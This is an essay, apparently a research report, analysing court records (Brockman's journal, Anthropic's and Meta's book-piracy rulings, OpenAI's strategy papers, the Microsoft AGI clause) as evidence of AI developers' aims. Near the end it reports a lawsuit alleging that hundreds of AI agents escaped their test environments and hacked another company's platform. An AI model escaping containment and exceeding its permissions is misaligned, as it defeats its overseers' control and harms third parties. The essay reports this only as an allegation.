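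Musk is also a party to most of the correspondence, because the lawsuit was about what the others had told him. He was a donor, co-chair until 2018, and had strong views about Google. People who needed his money had reason to write about DeepMind, urgency and AGI in terms he would like. The published emails contain much less of what Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote only to one another.

Some passages in the emails are blacked out, including a long one right after Brockman's line about a government project and another in Altman's December 2018 update on language models. The emails also omit some matters. In the same update, Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but told Musk he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

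The correspondence is also a poor guide to OpenAI's aims in 2026. Sutskever's plan for reaching AGI relied on video games, robot hands and competing agents. In February 2016 he thought the field was "doing pretty badly with language", and in December 2018 Altman still hoped only for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" within the next year. OpenAI later built its business on language models, with investors and executives who do not appear in these emails. Most evidence of its later plans comes from strategy papers disclosed in other lawsuits.

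## Greg Brockman's journal and the two readings of it

In 2010, five years before he helped found OpenAI, Greg Brockman began keeping a journal meant only for himself. Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery and built much of their case on a few entries from the autumn of 2017. Musk says these entries record a plan to deceive him about whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, while OpenAI says they record people trying not to deceive him. Neither side disputes that Brockman wrote the words, and much of the text around the best-known lines is now public, so the journal is an unusually good test of how much private notes can prove.

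### From Musk's ultimatum to 6 November

Musk gave his co-founders his ultimatum on 20 September 2017, and Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis sent Musk a fuller report on 22 September. According to The Verge, she wrote that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit and that Brockman and Sutskever were also willing to continue with it, but knew they "would need to provide a guarantee" that they would not go off and do something else.

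According to OpenAI's post *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which quotes Brockman's notes at length, Musk's demand for a guarantee became more specific in October. Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats, their promise not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement, which normally bars people from luring away colleagues. They considered these terms but did not agree. They also asked Zilis whether a for-profit that included Musk was still possible, and she said it might be, though not for six to nine months. A few weeks later, Musk was urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

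Brockman's entry for 6 November covers a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, breakfast with Sutskever, a talk with Zilis and a meeting with Musk. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) quotes its most damaging lines. After the breakfast, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", but that it was "not super clear how we get there". Later, while planning what to tell Musk, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and did not want to say it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He was "not feeling so great about all of this", and admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out".

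Brockman and Sutskever then told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had worked hard on Bill Gates, who had not even come by the office, and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. But he told them to go ahead, and offered to reduce his own title if a grander one would win over a donor. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

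Within days he wrote about conversion again. Under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

### Musk's reading

Musk's argument holds only if Brockman and his colleagues had a private plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company, told Musk something that contradicted it, and knew that the two conflicted.

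The evidence for a private plan is strong if "plan" means a preference, but much weaker if it means a decision. After their breakfast, Brockman and Sutskever "truly" wanted the b-corp. But in a conversation with Altman that Brockman noted in the same entry, Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and thought he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman cared most about keeping the other two motivated, and was ready to "figure out the b-corp" if they were going to be unhappy without one. Brockman eventually ranked a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first among their options, then a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", then quitting to start something of their own. The heading "our plan" sounds firmer, but the line about flipping contains a "maybe", and the published lines don't set a date for a conversion or assign anyone to arrange it.

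Under the California rule on promises, however, Musk does not need to show that there was a finished plan. It is enough that the person making the promise did not intend to keep it. Someone who meant to leave the nonprofit as soon as a suitable b-corp became available might fit that description.

The assurances are the weakest part of Musk's argument. Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic, and Brockman said through Zilis that he would *like* to continue with the nonprofit. On 6 November Brockman and Sutskever told Musk what they wanted to do next, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Nobody tells Musk "we are committed" in any of the quoted messages, and those are the words Brockman told himself they could not use. Gonzalez Rogers writes that Brockman and Altman "reaffirmed" their commitment, but that is her summary.

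Brockman's September assurance also reached Musk second-hand. The judge describes it as an email from Brockman to Zilis. The Verge describes the exhibit as an email from Zilis to Musk, and OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, calls it a report "filtered through Shivon Zilis". If The Verge and OpenAI are right, Musk read the assurance in the same email in which Zilis told him a guarantee was still needed.

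The timing is a further difficulty for Musk, because the speaker's intention when making the promise is what counts, and the September assurances came more than six weeks before the November entry about a lie. To use the entry against those assurances, a reader has to infer that Brockman and Altman already thought the same way in September. That is reasonable up to a point, since Brockman and Sutskever had doubted the nonprofit form since July and had been negotiating over a for-profit until the day of the ultimatum. But they had been negotiating with Musk, whose wealth manager had just registered a company for the purpose, so he almost certainly knew that they found a for-profit attractive. They could have hidden from him only that they still wanted one after he ended the talks, and that they now wanted to pursue it without him.

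As evidence of awareness, Musk's lawyers relied most on the sentence about a lie, although it is conditional. Brockman was considering an assurance that he and Sutskever might give, and he thought it would turn out to be a lie if they then formed a b-corp within three months. Taken literally, the sentence is a reason not to give the assurance.

A line further down is better evidence for Musk. Brockman wrote that he could not see them converting OpenAI "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted the for-profit, "just without him". Brockman was imagining a quarrel that had not happened yet. But "correctly" is his own judgement, and it is hard to see how Musk's story could be correct unless the others were keeping something from him.

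### OpenAI's reading

According to OpenAI, "committed" that autumn meant accepting the terms Zilis had relayed in October. Brockman and Sutskever feared that accepting would leave them stuck in a nonprofit that could not raise enough money while Musk left to build a rival inside Tesla. They also thought it would be deceptive to accept and later set up a for-profit without Musk's approval. So they turned the terms down, and on this account they never told the lie Brockman was worried about.

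The next line in the journal supports OpenAI. Brockman wrote that their "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", and that they wanted to see how much they could raise. He had rejected one statement to Musk and was drafting another that he thought was true. He later recorded telling Musk something close to this draft, although the published notes do not show whether he mentioned the concerns. He also estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that, for the moment, more money would not speed it up. If he believed that, it made sense for him and Sutskever to try raising donations first, and they may well have meant what they told Musk.

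Messages from September also suggest that OpenAI did not invent this meaning of "committed" for the lawsuit. Musk demanded a "firm commitment to stay" in his ultimatum, and two days later Zilis told him about the guarantee. The evidence for its terms, including the board seats and the promise not to quit, is mainly OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI also shows that Musk's lawyers shortened some quotations in ways that helped him. In their filing they wrote that he had insisted in 2017 on OpenAI remaining an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". They took the phrase from notes of a September 2017 call, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to a b-corp, or perhaps an ordinary company, that was still "essentially philanthropic". He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" but was plainly discussing a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers repeated the lawyers' version in her order, writing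 that Musk had insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published the longer passage the following day. (Courts have a rule about putting the rest of a document before a jury.)

Musk's lawyers made another cut that matters more for interpreting the journal. They ended the quotation about honesty at "the for profit" and left out "just without him". The shortened quotation makes Brockman seem to admit hiding his wish for a for-profit, which Musk had also wanted only weeks earlier. In the full sentence, he admits hiding a wish to exclude Musk. That is still awkward for Brockman, but it does not support the claim that the founders hid a sudden turn towards profit.

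OpenAI explains this sentence less well than the one about a lie. It maintains that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a b-corp "was not a secret" and that they shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. Yet the only conversation it describes from that October was with Zilis, about a b-corp that included Musk. It cites no message in which anyone told Musk that the two would still like a b-corp without him. It also concedes that in early November the others "privately considered" removing him from the board. It does not discuss the lines under "our plan", which Brockman wrote days after telling Musk that he wanted to raise money in the nonprofit.

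OpenAI's extracts are also selective. In its commentary, the company quotes lines from the 6 November entry that help its case but are missing from the longer passages it reproduces, including a note that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". The two sides' versions together still do not make up the whole entry.

The two readings conflict less than the lawyers' arguments suggest. Brockman seems to have refused to tell Musk one particular lie while knowingly withholding something else from him. OpenAI's reading better fits the sentence about a lie, and Musk's better fits the sentence about honesty. Withholding information could have mattered legally, because concealment and nondisclosure can count as fraud in California, as false statements can. But the published journal text is good evidence only that Brockman preferred a for-profit and wanted Musk gone. It is fairly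 weak evidence that he meant to mislead Musk when he sent his assurance in September.

### Brockman's explanation in court

Brockman testified over several days in early May 2026. According to Lopatto and Lawler's (2026) live summary from the courtroom, he described the journal as stream of thought, with disorganised notes that sometimes contradicted one another. He found it "very painful" to see such personal writing in court, but said there was nothing in it he was ashamed of. *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* reports that he also told the jury he sometimes noted down other people's thoughts. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that he denied ever having committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

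Anyone can confirm part of Brockman's explanation by reading the entry, which matters because a defendant explaining old notes to a jury has every reason to make them sound tentative. In his notes of the conversation with Altman and Sutskever, he labels each remark with the speaker's name. The long passage about Gates and frightened donors records Musk's side of the meeting, so OpenAI prints it in a different colour. Someone who quoted a single sentence from either passage could easily attribute Altman's or Musk's opinion to Brockman.

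The explanation is less convincing for the lines that Musk relied on most. Brockman wrote "we truly want the b-corp" as a conclusion that he and Sutskever had reached together, and he didn't attribute "we want him out" to anyone else. The line about Musk's "story" is slightly less clear, because it comes soon after Brockman's notes of what Zilis had told him. But he was writing about "us" turning OpenAI into a for-profit, so the thought was probably his own.

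The stream-of-thought defence weakens the journal more as evidence of Brockman's purpose than as evidence of his knowledge. If he was trying out ideas, a single line cannot show what he finally decided, but it can still show that an idea had occurred to him. By 6 November he had seen that an assurance about the nonprofit might turn out to be false, and that Musk might later accuse them of dishonesty with some justice.

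Observers disagreed about how well Brockman came across when he testified. The legal blog post *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called his notes the most damaging evidence against OpenAI but found him a calm and credible witness. Local News Matters also described him as generally calm and precise. Lopatto, however, wrote that his habit of correcting lawyers over small points did not help him recover from journal entries that made him "look unreliable".

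### When Brockman wrote about $1 billion

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman at length about another line from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman's stake in OpenAI was by then worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo repeatedly asked why, if $1 billion would have satisfied him, he had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's charity. Lopatto thought Brockman sounded nervous and not especially convincing in reply.

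Accounts differ on when he wrote the line. Gonzalez Rogers dates it to September 2017 without giving a day, and Bloomberg Law gives only the year. Atkins (2026) writes in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman asked himself the question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

The line's value as evidence depends on when Brockman wrote it. Until 20 September the founders were openly negotiating with Musk over shares in a for-profit company, and a founder in such talks would naturally ask what his share might be worth. If Brockman wrote the line then, it shows an interest in money but contradicts nothing he had told Musk. If he wrote it in the last week of September, after Musk had received the assurance, it is some evidence that the assurance was insincere.

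The surrounding lines point to the earlier date. Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and worried that "accepting Elon's terms" would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". These worries fit someone still considering an offer, and the offer before 20 September was a company under Musk's control. They would fit less well after Musk had declared the discussions over. Atkins's "days after" is possible if Brockman was writing at the very end of the month. Alternatively, the report may have merged this entry with the one about "making the billions", which dates from just after the November meeting.

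Whatever its date, the line shows that money was among the things Brockman wanted, but he had other reasons for wanting to be free of Musk. He told the jury that when he and Sutskever refused to give Musk unilateral control at a meeting in 2017, Musk circled the table and Brockman feared Musk was about to hit him. Instead, Musk picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made and stormed out. This is one participant's story about an opponent, but if it is broadly true, Brockman could have wanted to "get out from Elon" for reasons other than money.

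### What the courts decided

In her order of 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers considered the journal only once in her legal analysis of the fraud claim. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about the nonprofit. In support, she wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because it would be "a lie". In that analysis she left out the condition about three months, though she had quoted it in full earlier in the order.

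OpenAI had argued that Altman's and Brockman's assurances were at best "expressions of present feeling", too vague for a fraud claim. The judge had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises, but in January she ruled that the assurances concerned a potential fact, the existence and maintenance of the nonprofit structure. She thought their timing mattered to Musk's damages and to the deadline for suing, but not to whether they could count as misrepresentations.

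The judge also left it to a jury to decide whether Musk had relied on the assurances. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his quarterly donations in August 2017, a month before he received any of them. Musk answered that he had kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, which came to just under $10 million after he left the board. The judge did not decide whether Musk's reading of the journal was correct.

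Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, so no jury decided that as a question of fraud. His remaining claims were against OpenAI, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and against Microsoft, for helping with a breach of duty. To win on the charitable trust claim, he had to show that he had attached conditions to his gifts and that OpenAI had broken them, but not that Brockman had meant to deceive him. The journal still mattered at trial, mainly as evidence of the founders' motives and of whose story to believe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony and quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

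On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had brought his remaining claims too late, and the judge, who had the final decision, adopted that finding. No court has ruled on which reading of the journal is right. The jurors could have reached the same answer under either reading, because a deadline of this kind depends largely on when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue. If he should have known years earlier, any attempt to keep the facts from him had failed, but that does not show whether anyone had made such an attempt.

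An appeal would also be unlikely to settle whether Brockman meant to deceive Musk. Musk would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. Even then, he would ordinarily revive only the claims he took to trial, and neither of his claims against OpenAI depended on that question.

The trial was even less informative about OpenAI's technical aims. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers early on to keep the dangers of AI out of the case, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that they did not entirely succeed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the court that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage". But the jurors did not have to decide what the founders were trying to build, or how far they meant it to exceed human ability.

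The published parts of Brockman's notes contain little on that subject. On the September 2017 call, Sutskever suggested making the mission to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", apparently meaning existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. Musk agreed that it sounded better than the alternative they were discussing. The remark is consistent with what OpenAI was telling the public by then. The extracts do not mention superintelligence, but they come from entries that the lawyers chose for a dispute about corporate form, so the omission is weak evidence about what Brockman wrote elsewhere in a journal he had kept for years.

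### The journal in the copyright case

Newspapers, including *The New York Times*, and a group of authors have also sought the journal in their copyright litigation against OpenAI in federal court in New York. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them portions of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In the same order she told the company to produce 88 million logs of its models' output from before it installed a filter to stop them from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. She put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI and said she would explain the order in a later opinion.

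The plaintiffs in New York are probably less interested in Brockman's opinion of Musk than in anything he wrote about where OpenAI got its training data, or whether its staff thought they needed permission to use it. The public could learn more about how OpenAI built its models from those passages than from the entries in Musk's case. But Wang only ordered OpenAI to give them to the plaintiffs, so outsiders will probably see them only if someone files them in open court.

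## Roadmaps and strategy papers disclosed in other AI lawsuits

The founders' emails and Brockman's journal consist mostly of remarks, and their writers could change their minds without telling anyone. A plan that management has approved and begun to carry out is harder to disown. Adopting such a plan insincerely is expensive because it ties up people and money. The plan also sets out what should happen next, so an outsider can compare it with what the company did.

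Lawsuits over copyright, competition and investment have made public some AI developers' plans, or enough records to reconstruct them. The lawyers found very little evidence about superintelligence, which they were not looking for.

### Plans, drafts and pitches

Several kinds of document can be mistaken for plans. A draft describes a plan that nobody has approved yet. An options paper gives a decision-maker several courses of action, often including one or two that its writers expect to be rejected. A team pitching its own management for money, staff or chips has good reason to promise big results soon. An engineer who wants ten thousand more GPUs may write that they will bring superintelligence by 2028, whether or not the executives who allocate the chips believe it.

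A pitch can have the same headings, dates and budget tables as the plan that management later adopts, so the text alone often will not show which one a document is. It helps to know who received the document, whether the writer was asking for a decision or reporting one, and whether hiring, spending or a contract followed. GeekWire describes a confidential Microsoft memo from June 2019, a month before the company announced its first investment in OpenAI. A memo from that stage can show what Microsoft's executives were weighing, but the investment is much better evidence of what they decided.

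A pitch is better evidence if the decision-makers accepted it, because it then shows what they had been told when they agreed. They may still have agreed for other reasons. For example, a board that approves a data centre after reading a paper about superintelligence may do so because it expects to rent out the chips.

### Anthropic's permanent library

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the clearest case so far of a judge using an AI developer's internal records to determine its purpose. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books. American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and a judge weighing that defence must consider the purpose of the use. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train its models. The authors replied that it had also copied them to build a library.

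In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the authors on that point. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. Anthropic took at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) that June and at least two million from another site in July 2022. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". It later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept them.

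In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut up and scanned.

Together, these records contain most of the features of a plan, including a goal, a person hired to pursue it and a large budget, though Alsup cites no single document headed "plan". Even more telling, Anthropic kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again, which makes little sense if training was the only purpose. Alsup concluded that building a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use that did not excuse the piracy. He found that the training itself was fair use, as was scanning the books Anthropic had bought.

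Alsup reached this result by treating the messages as evidence of a practice, rather than by deciding what anyone at Anthropic secretly wanted. Following a 2023 Supreme Court decision, he wrote that what a copyist "says or thinks or feels" matters only so far as it shows what the copyist does with the work. Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith, but Alsup said that this was not the basis of his decision, though it would matter to whether any infringement was wilful. Lawmakers could likewise define the purpose of an AI project by what the developer builds, pays for and keeps, and enforcers would then have less need to work out what developers were thinking.

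The order is less reliable as a history of Anthropic's thinking. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to draw reasonable inferences in the authors' favour. He also counted gaps in the record against the company, which had handed over a spreadsheet of its training data and then taken it back. He quotes chief executive Dario Amodei on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog" to explain why Anthropic pirated books in 2021, and again to describe Turvey's task in 2024. He cites the same exhibit both times without dating it, so a reader cannot tell which decision Amodei was writing about.

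### Meta's decision to train on pirated books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta's plan for acquiring books changed. Meta's staff badly wanted books, and one employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. In October 2022 the company downloaded LibGen to test whether such books improved its models, and it intended to seek licences if they did.

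When Meta tried to license works, publishers mostly did not hold the necessary rights, some apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies "following escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg". It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing. In early 2024, it downloaded Anna's Archive, an even larger compilation of pirate libraries.

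The $100 million figure could easily mislead readers. Someone at Meta discussed spending that much on licensing, but Chhabria's order does not describe anyone approving it, and the company dropped licensing within months. The decision to use LibGen is much better evidence of what Meta meant to do, because the company carried it out. "Escalation" means only that the question of using LibGen reached Zuckerberg, who probably approved, though the order does not quote his answer.

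None of this changed the result much. Chhabria thought it unclear whether bad faith still matters in fair use cases, and wrote that even if it does, "it doesn't move the needle here". Fair use depends largely on whether the copying will produce substitutes for the original work, he reasoned, and a copier's morals have little effect on that. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. Its internal forecast of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years was evidence that the use was commercial, but it wasn't enough to turn even the part of the test concerned with purpose against Meta.

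Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books could be harder to defend if a company had *designed* its model to produce competing works. The plaintiffs produced evidence that Meta wanted Llama to imitate certain writers' styles, but he found no indication that Meta had developed it to write rival books. An internal document setting that goal might have counted for more than the messages about piracy, because it would have been relevant to a question he had to decide and the messages mostly were not.

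The two judges also disagreed about how to describe the purpose of acquiring books. Alsup judged Anthropic's acquisition separately from its training. Chhabria said that Meta's downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which was training, and noted that he was departing from Alsup. The facts partly explain the difference, since Anthropic kept books it had ruled out for training and the authors suing Meta could not show that it had done the same, but the judges would probably have disagreed on identical facts. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal the part of the ruling on downloading, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Chhabria had warned them that the appeals court rarely accepts such early appeals.

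A ban on superintelligence would raise the same problem. Suppose a developer's roadmap ends at automating the company's own AI research. An enforcer who reasoned like Chhabria would ask about the ultimate purpose of the automated research, and might find the answer in the company's other statements about superintelligence. One who reasoned like Alsup might treat the automated researcher as a project with its own purpose. More documents would not settle this, so the law would have to specify whether working on a step towards superintelligence counts as trying to build it.

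### OpenAI's "super assistant"

OpenAI's best-known strategy paper became public through a lawsuit to which OpenAI was not a party. The US Justice Department had won a ruling in 2024 that Google illegally monopolised internet search, and in 2025 the two sides were arguing about remedies. The lawyers wanted to know OpenAI's plans because chatbots might become rivals to search engines. The paper is titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" and dates from late 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*.

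OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that "deeply understands you" and serves as the user's interface to the internet, according to a strategy paper covered in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed*. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* calls the paper a confidential roadmap for the first half of 2025 and reports that the assistant would handle tasks and take actions on the user's behalf.

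The strategy paper looks more like an adopted plan than a pitch. It covers a specific half-year and describes where the product should go, and OpenAI's later conduct fits it: in January 2025 the company released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. But much of the paper is blacked out, and the published accounts do not say who approved it or how many people and chips OpenAI assigned to it. Outsiders can be fairly confident that OpenAI wanted to build such an assistant, mainly because it then began building one.

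The paper is poor evidence of whether OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. "Super" here refers to the assistant's range and its familiarity with the user, not to superhuman abilities. The paper also covers only ChatGPT, and a company can have a half-year product strategy alongside a much longer research plan. If OpenAI had a plan for superintelligence in late 2024, it probably wouldn't appear in a paper on how ChatGPT should compete.

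### When "AGI" meant $100 billion

Even a complete, approved document can mislead readers who do not know what its writers meant by their terms. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft are the best example, because the term "AGI" had a legal effect in them. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), so the two companies needed a way to determine when that had happened.

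Microsoft and OpenAI's original contract, from 2019, defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract called it "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The article reported the 36-page agreement when it became a trial exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. An outsider would expect roughly this definition, though "most" and "economically valuable" leave plenty of room for argument.

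Under a 2023 agreement, according to a December 2024 news report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the capability test, but the passage Willison quotes mentions only profit. It is unclear which account is right, because the reporters relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors rather than the agreement itself.

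The profit test makes more sense as a commercial safeguard than as a theory of intelligence. A general definition would have let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by announcing a breakthrough that Microsoft could not easily dispute. With a profit threshold, investors could expect OpenAI's technology to be able to earn their full return before they lost anything.

Suppose an investigator found a 2024 message in which an OpenAI finance executive wrote "no AGI before 2030". The executive might have meant only that OpenAI's systems would not be able to generate $100 billion by then. OpenAI was losing money, and The Decoder reports that it did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. But the investigator might read the message as a forecast about technology, or even as proof that OpenAI was not trying to build AGI soon. A researcher at OpenAI could have written "AGI before 2030" in the same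 week, using the Charter's definition, without disagreeing with the executive. "We have reached AGI" would be just as ambiguous, since OpenAI's lawyers could use it as a move in a negotiation.

The date of a message matters too, because the companies kept changing the arrangement. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the AGI clause is dead.

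The trial probably produced another example. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports, citing planning documents from early 2023, that Microsoft "targeted" a $92 billion return on roughly $13 billion. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* calls the figure a projection and says Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote a memo to the board in January 2023. But according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*, the memo used the phrase "target redemption amount", and the amount was to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025.

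The $92 billion was more likely a limit, written into the deal, on how much Microsoft could eventually take out. It grew by a fixed percentage every year until it was reached, which forecasts do not normally do. A limit would also explain why the figure is close to the $100 billion reported for all the early investors together. Nadella told Musk's lawyer to write down "92", or "zero", or "negative", which fits this reading. Microsoft certainly hoped for a large return, but the $92 billion does not show how large a return it expected.

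### What the 2026 disclosures add

The largest recent release of records came on 17 September 2026, when documents in the copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft became public. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that employees of both companies had acknowledged for years that AI tools trained on news articles would probably replace publishers, and that one Microsoft director called the practice possibly the "largest theft of labor in human history". OpenAI's head of ChatGPT warned that publishers faced an "existential threat" (Katz, 2026). The Authors Guild says in *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) that top executives knew their copying of books was illegal, but the guild is suing both companies and is describing legal briefs.

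These remarks may matter a great deal to a jury in a copyright trial. But they are evidence of what the speakers knew or predicted, not of a purpose or plan, and the Microsoft director was plainly criticising the practice.

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* added little. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* (2026) reports that AGI was "ever-present" but not discussed directly. The Verge describes early trial exhibits, but the technical goals in them date largely from OpenAI's first years.

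Published court records therefore seem to contain few, if any, recent roadmaps that set superintelligence or automated AI research as a goal. This is only weak evidence that developers have no such roadmaps, because nobody in these cases had to prove such an aim, and so they had little reason to demand or file the documents. Research plans are also among the records a company would fight hardest to keep sealed.

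A lawsuit filed in California in November 2026 could produce more direct evidence of developers' aims. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. They allege, for instance, that hundreds of agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will have reason to ask what the developers knew about controlling their systems, and perhaps what more powerful systems they were planning. One defendant is called SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., but the name is weak evidence of its aims, because a company can choose such a name to attract investors without assigning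 any engineers to build superintelligence.

### What a superintelligence roadmap would contain

A roadmap would show that a company aims to build superintelligence only if it set a capability target clearly beyond human ability. The term "AGI" would not be enough, because it has had many meanings at OpenAI alone. "Superintelligence" would be enough only if the roadmap defined it, for example as a system that outperforms the company's best researchers in every field the company works in. The target would also have to be separate from commercial success, or the roadmap would describe only a product.

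A date makes the target easier to check, because a company that falls behind schedule has to respond, whereas it can hold a distant aspiration for decades without acting on it. An investigator could see whether the company added researchers, moved the date or quietly dropped the goal. Missing the deadline would not be evidence that the company lacked the aim, as Sutskever's over-optimistic forecasts from 2017 show.

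A budget is evidence of this goal only if it includes spending that a company without the goal would not make. Good evidence would be a large share of computing power reserved for systems that improve themselves, especially if the company took it from a service that customers were paying for, since that sacrifice would be hard to explain as marketing.

Finally, someone with the power to commit those resources must have approved the roadmap. Board minutes or a signed budget would be the simplest proof, but an investigator could also infer approval from the spending, much as Alsup inferred Anthropic's purpose from its library. Without approval, even a document with specific dates and figures could still be a pitch.

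Developers sometimes publish parts of their roadmaps themselves. In October 2025 Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced that the company had set an internal goal of creating a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That goal names both a capability and a date, which makes it more explicit than anything in the court records described here. But an automated researcher is not necessarily a superintelligence. To prove that OpenAI wanted the researcher in order to build a superintelligence, an investigator would need to know what the company planned to have it work on.

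## From a private remark to proof of purpose

An investigator looking for an approved and funded roadmap towards superintelligence may find only remarks, such as a line in a chat, a note after a meeting or a boast to a recruit. To use a remark against the company in an American court, a lawyer must get it admitted as evidence and then persuade a judge or jury that it shows what the company was trying to do. The first step is usually easier, at least for the company's opponents.

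### What the evidence rules require

Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a party offering a document in federal court need only produce enough evidence of authenticity for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party says it is. For a chat message, the account name, the server log and a mention of a meeting the author attended would normally be enough. The document must also be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, even slightly. The judge can still exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

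The rule against hearsay is a bigger obstacle. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. If an engineer wrote "we are training the model to improve itself", and a lawyer offers the message to prove that the team was doing so, the rule bars it unless an exclusion or exception applies. Several exclusions and exceptions together cover most internal records.

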